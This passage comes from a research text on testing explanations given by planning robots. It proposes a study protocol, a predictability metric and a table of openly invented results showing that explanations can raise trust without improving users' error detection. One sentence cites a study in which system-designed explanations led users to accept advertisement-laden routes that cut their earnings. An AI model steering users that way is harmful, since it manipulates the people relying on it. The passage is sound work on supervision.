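When several explanations are equally small, a designer could give the one people like best. In the 2019 report by Zahedi and colleagues, for example, participants preferred explanations about effects. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, the plans in that report involved transporting cargo, so the finding doesn't come from another map-reading task.

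However, people do not always prefer the explanation that helps them most. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* compared ways of presenting a reinforcement-learning agent's policy. People found explanations in ordinary language significantly more usable, but they predicted the agent's behaviour better from a decision tree. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) adapted the choice of explanation to each person. Participants made fewer mistakes when the choice was based on both their preferences and their performance than when it was based on their preferences alone.

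It is therefore safer to settle a tie by testing what people can work out from each explanation. For example, a tester could give each of Fetch's two MMEs to a different group and ask whether the robot could crouch instead of tucking its arm. People can work out that it couldn't only from {a, c}, whichever pair they prefer.

### A test protocol

The gaps in the commander study suggest a better design. Researchers would record what each participant believed beforehand, assign explanations at random, and measure judgement, prediction and error detection separately.

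1. Ask participants to plan the task themselves before they see the system's plan. The route they draw is their foil, and it shows whether the system's estimate of M_O was right. Unlike direct questions about the map, this task doesn't give the corrections away.
2. Show the system's plan. Record whether participants think it is the best one and whether they want an explanation.
3. Assign participants at random to an MCE, the full difference or no explanation, whatever they said they wanted. This keeps the people who don't ask in the analysis.
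4. Ask again whether the plan works and whether it is the best. Some of the plans should be inferior even in M_S, so that nobody can score well by approving everything.
5. Give participants new tasks, and ask what the system will do before showing them.
6. Show plans that contain planted errors, mixed with sound plans, and ask participants which ones they would stop.
7. Ask participants to redraw the map or describe the robot's rules, to find out which beliefs they changed.

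Every group has to get its explanation in the same format. Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues found in *VizXP* that people understood model-reconciliation explanations better as pictures than as text. If one group saw the MCE on a map and another read the full difference in a paragraph, a tester couldn't tell whether the results were due to length or format. A fourth group could receive a true but irrelevant fact about the map, to check whether people become more accepting after any explanation at all.

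For the prediction step, Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, provide a simple measure. If S is the set of possible states, π_R(s) is what the robot does in state s, and π_U(s) is what the user expects it to do, the user's knowledge is

K = (number of states in which π_U(s) = π_R(s)) / |S|.

A score of 1 means the user can predict the robot everywhere. This is the same idea as simulatability for language models, applied to a robot's actions.

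The result can depend on which states are chosen. Before a drive, Fetch's arm can be tucked or out, and its torso can be raised or lowered, which makes four states. An operator who knows none of the three facts expects the robot to move at once in all of them. That expectation is right only when the arm is tucked and the torso is lowered, so K is 0.25. After hearing (a), the operator also expects a tuck whenever the arm is out, and K rises to 0.75. They are still wrong when the arm is tucked and the torso is raised, because they don't expect a crouch.

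If the tester used only drives that start with the arm out, K would jump from 0 to 1 and the MCE would appear to have taught the operator everything, whereas K would stay at 0 if every drive started with the arm tucked and the torso raised. A fair test needs tasks on which the explanation should help and tasks that depend on the facts it left out. The tester should report the two kinds separately, since an average over all states doesn't show which situations the operator gets wrong.

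Participants must have some way of noticing the planted errors, such as a photograph of rubble in a passage that the robot reports as open. The explanation should come from the same faulty model as the plan, as it would in real use. Someone who objects to every plan will catch every error, so the tester has to subtract the share of sound plans that participants would stop from the share of faulty plans they would stop.

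### When acceptance rises and prediction does not

Suppose a tester follows this protocol with 90 people who play the commander, 30 in each group. In the MCE group, the robot reports that the passage at the bottom is open. Each participant judges the robot's route, predicts its route on four new tasks that depend on rubble elsewhere in the building, and then reviews two faulty routes and two sound ones. The numbers in this table are invented.

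| Invented results | No explanation | MCE | Full difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged this route the best | 9 of 30 (30%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Predicted the route on new tasks | 48 of 120 (40%) | 49 of 120 (41%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Stopped a faulty route | 33 of 60 (55%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Stopped a sound route | 18 of 60 (30%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
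| Mean trust, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The MCE works as defined, raising acceptance of the route by 60 percentage points with one short message. Prediction accuracy barely changes, because the message doesn't mention the rubble that determines the new routes. Participants in the MCE group stop fewer faulty routes than those with no explanation, but they also stop fewer sound ones. The gap between the rates at which participants stop faulty and sound routes is 25 percentage points in both groups. The explanation makes participants more willing to approve routes, but no better at telling good ones from bad ones. In the full-difference group, the gap is 45 points.

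A tester who measured only trust would conclude that the MCE was the best of the three. Trust ratings measure how people feel about a system, which can change even when their knowledge of it doesn't. A commander who learns from an explanation that the robot often mistakes shadows for openings should trust the robot less, but a tester hoping for higher ratings would count that explanation as a failure.

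The real commander study has the same limitation. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. More trust did no harm because every route in the game worked, but participants could have given the same ratings if the robot's map had been wrong. In the designer-explanation study by Caglar and colleagues, mean trust was highest in the group that most often accepted routes with advertisements, and those routes lowered their hourly earnings.

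Ratings can still show that an explanation is tiring or annoying, and operators may ignore a system whose messages they dislike. But measuring error detection takes more work than collecting ratings. With the invented rates above, a tester would need about 390 independent answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 55% to 45% in the share of faulty routes that people stop. Two answers from the same person are not fully independent, so 30 people per group would be far too few. A study of that size can easily confirm that operators accept an explanation without detecting that it makes their supervision worse.
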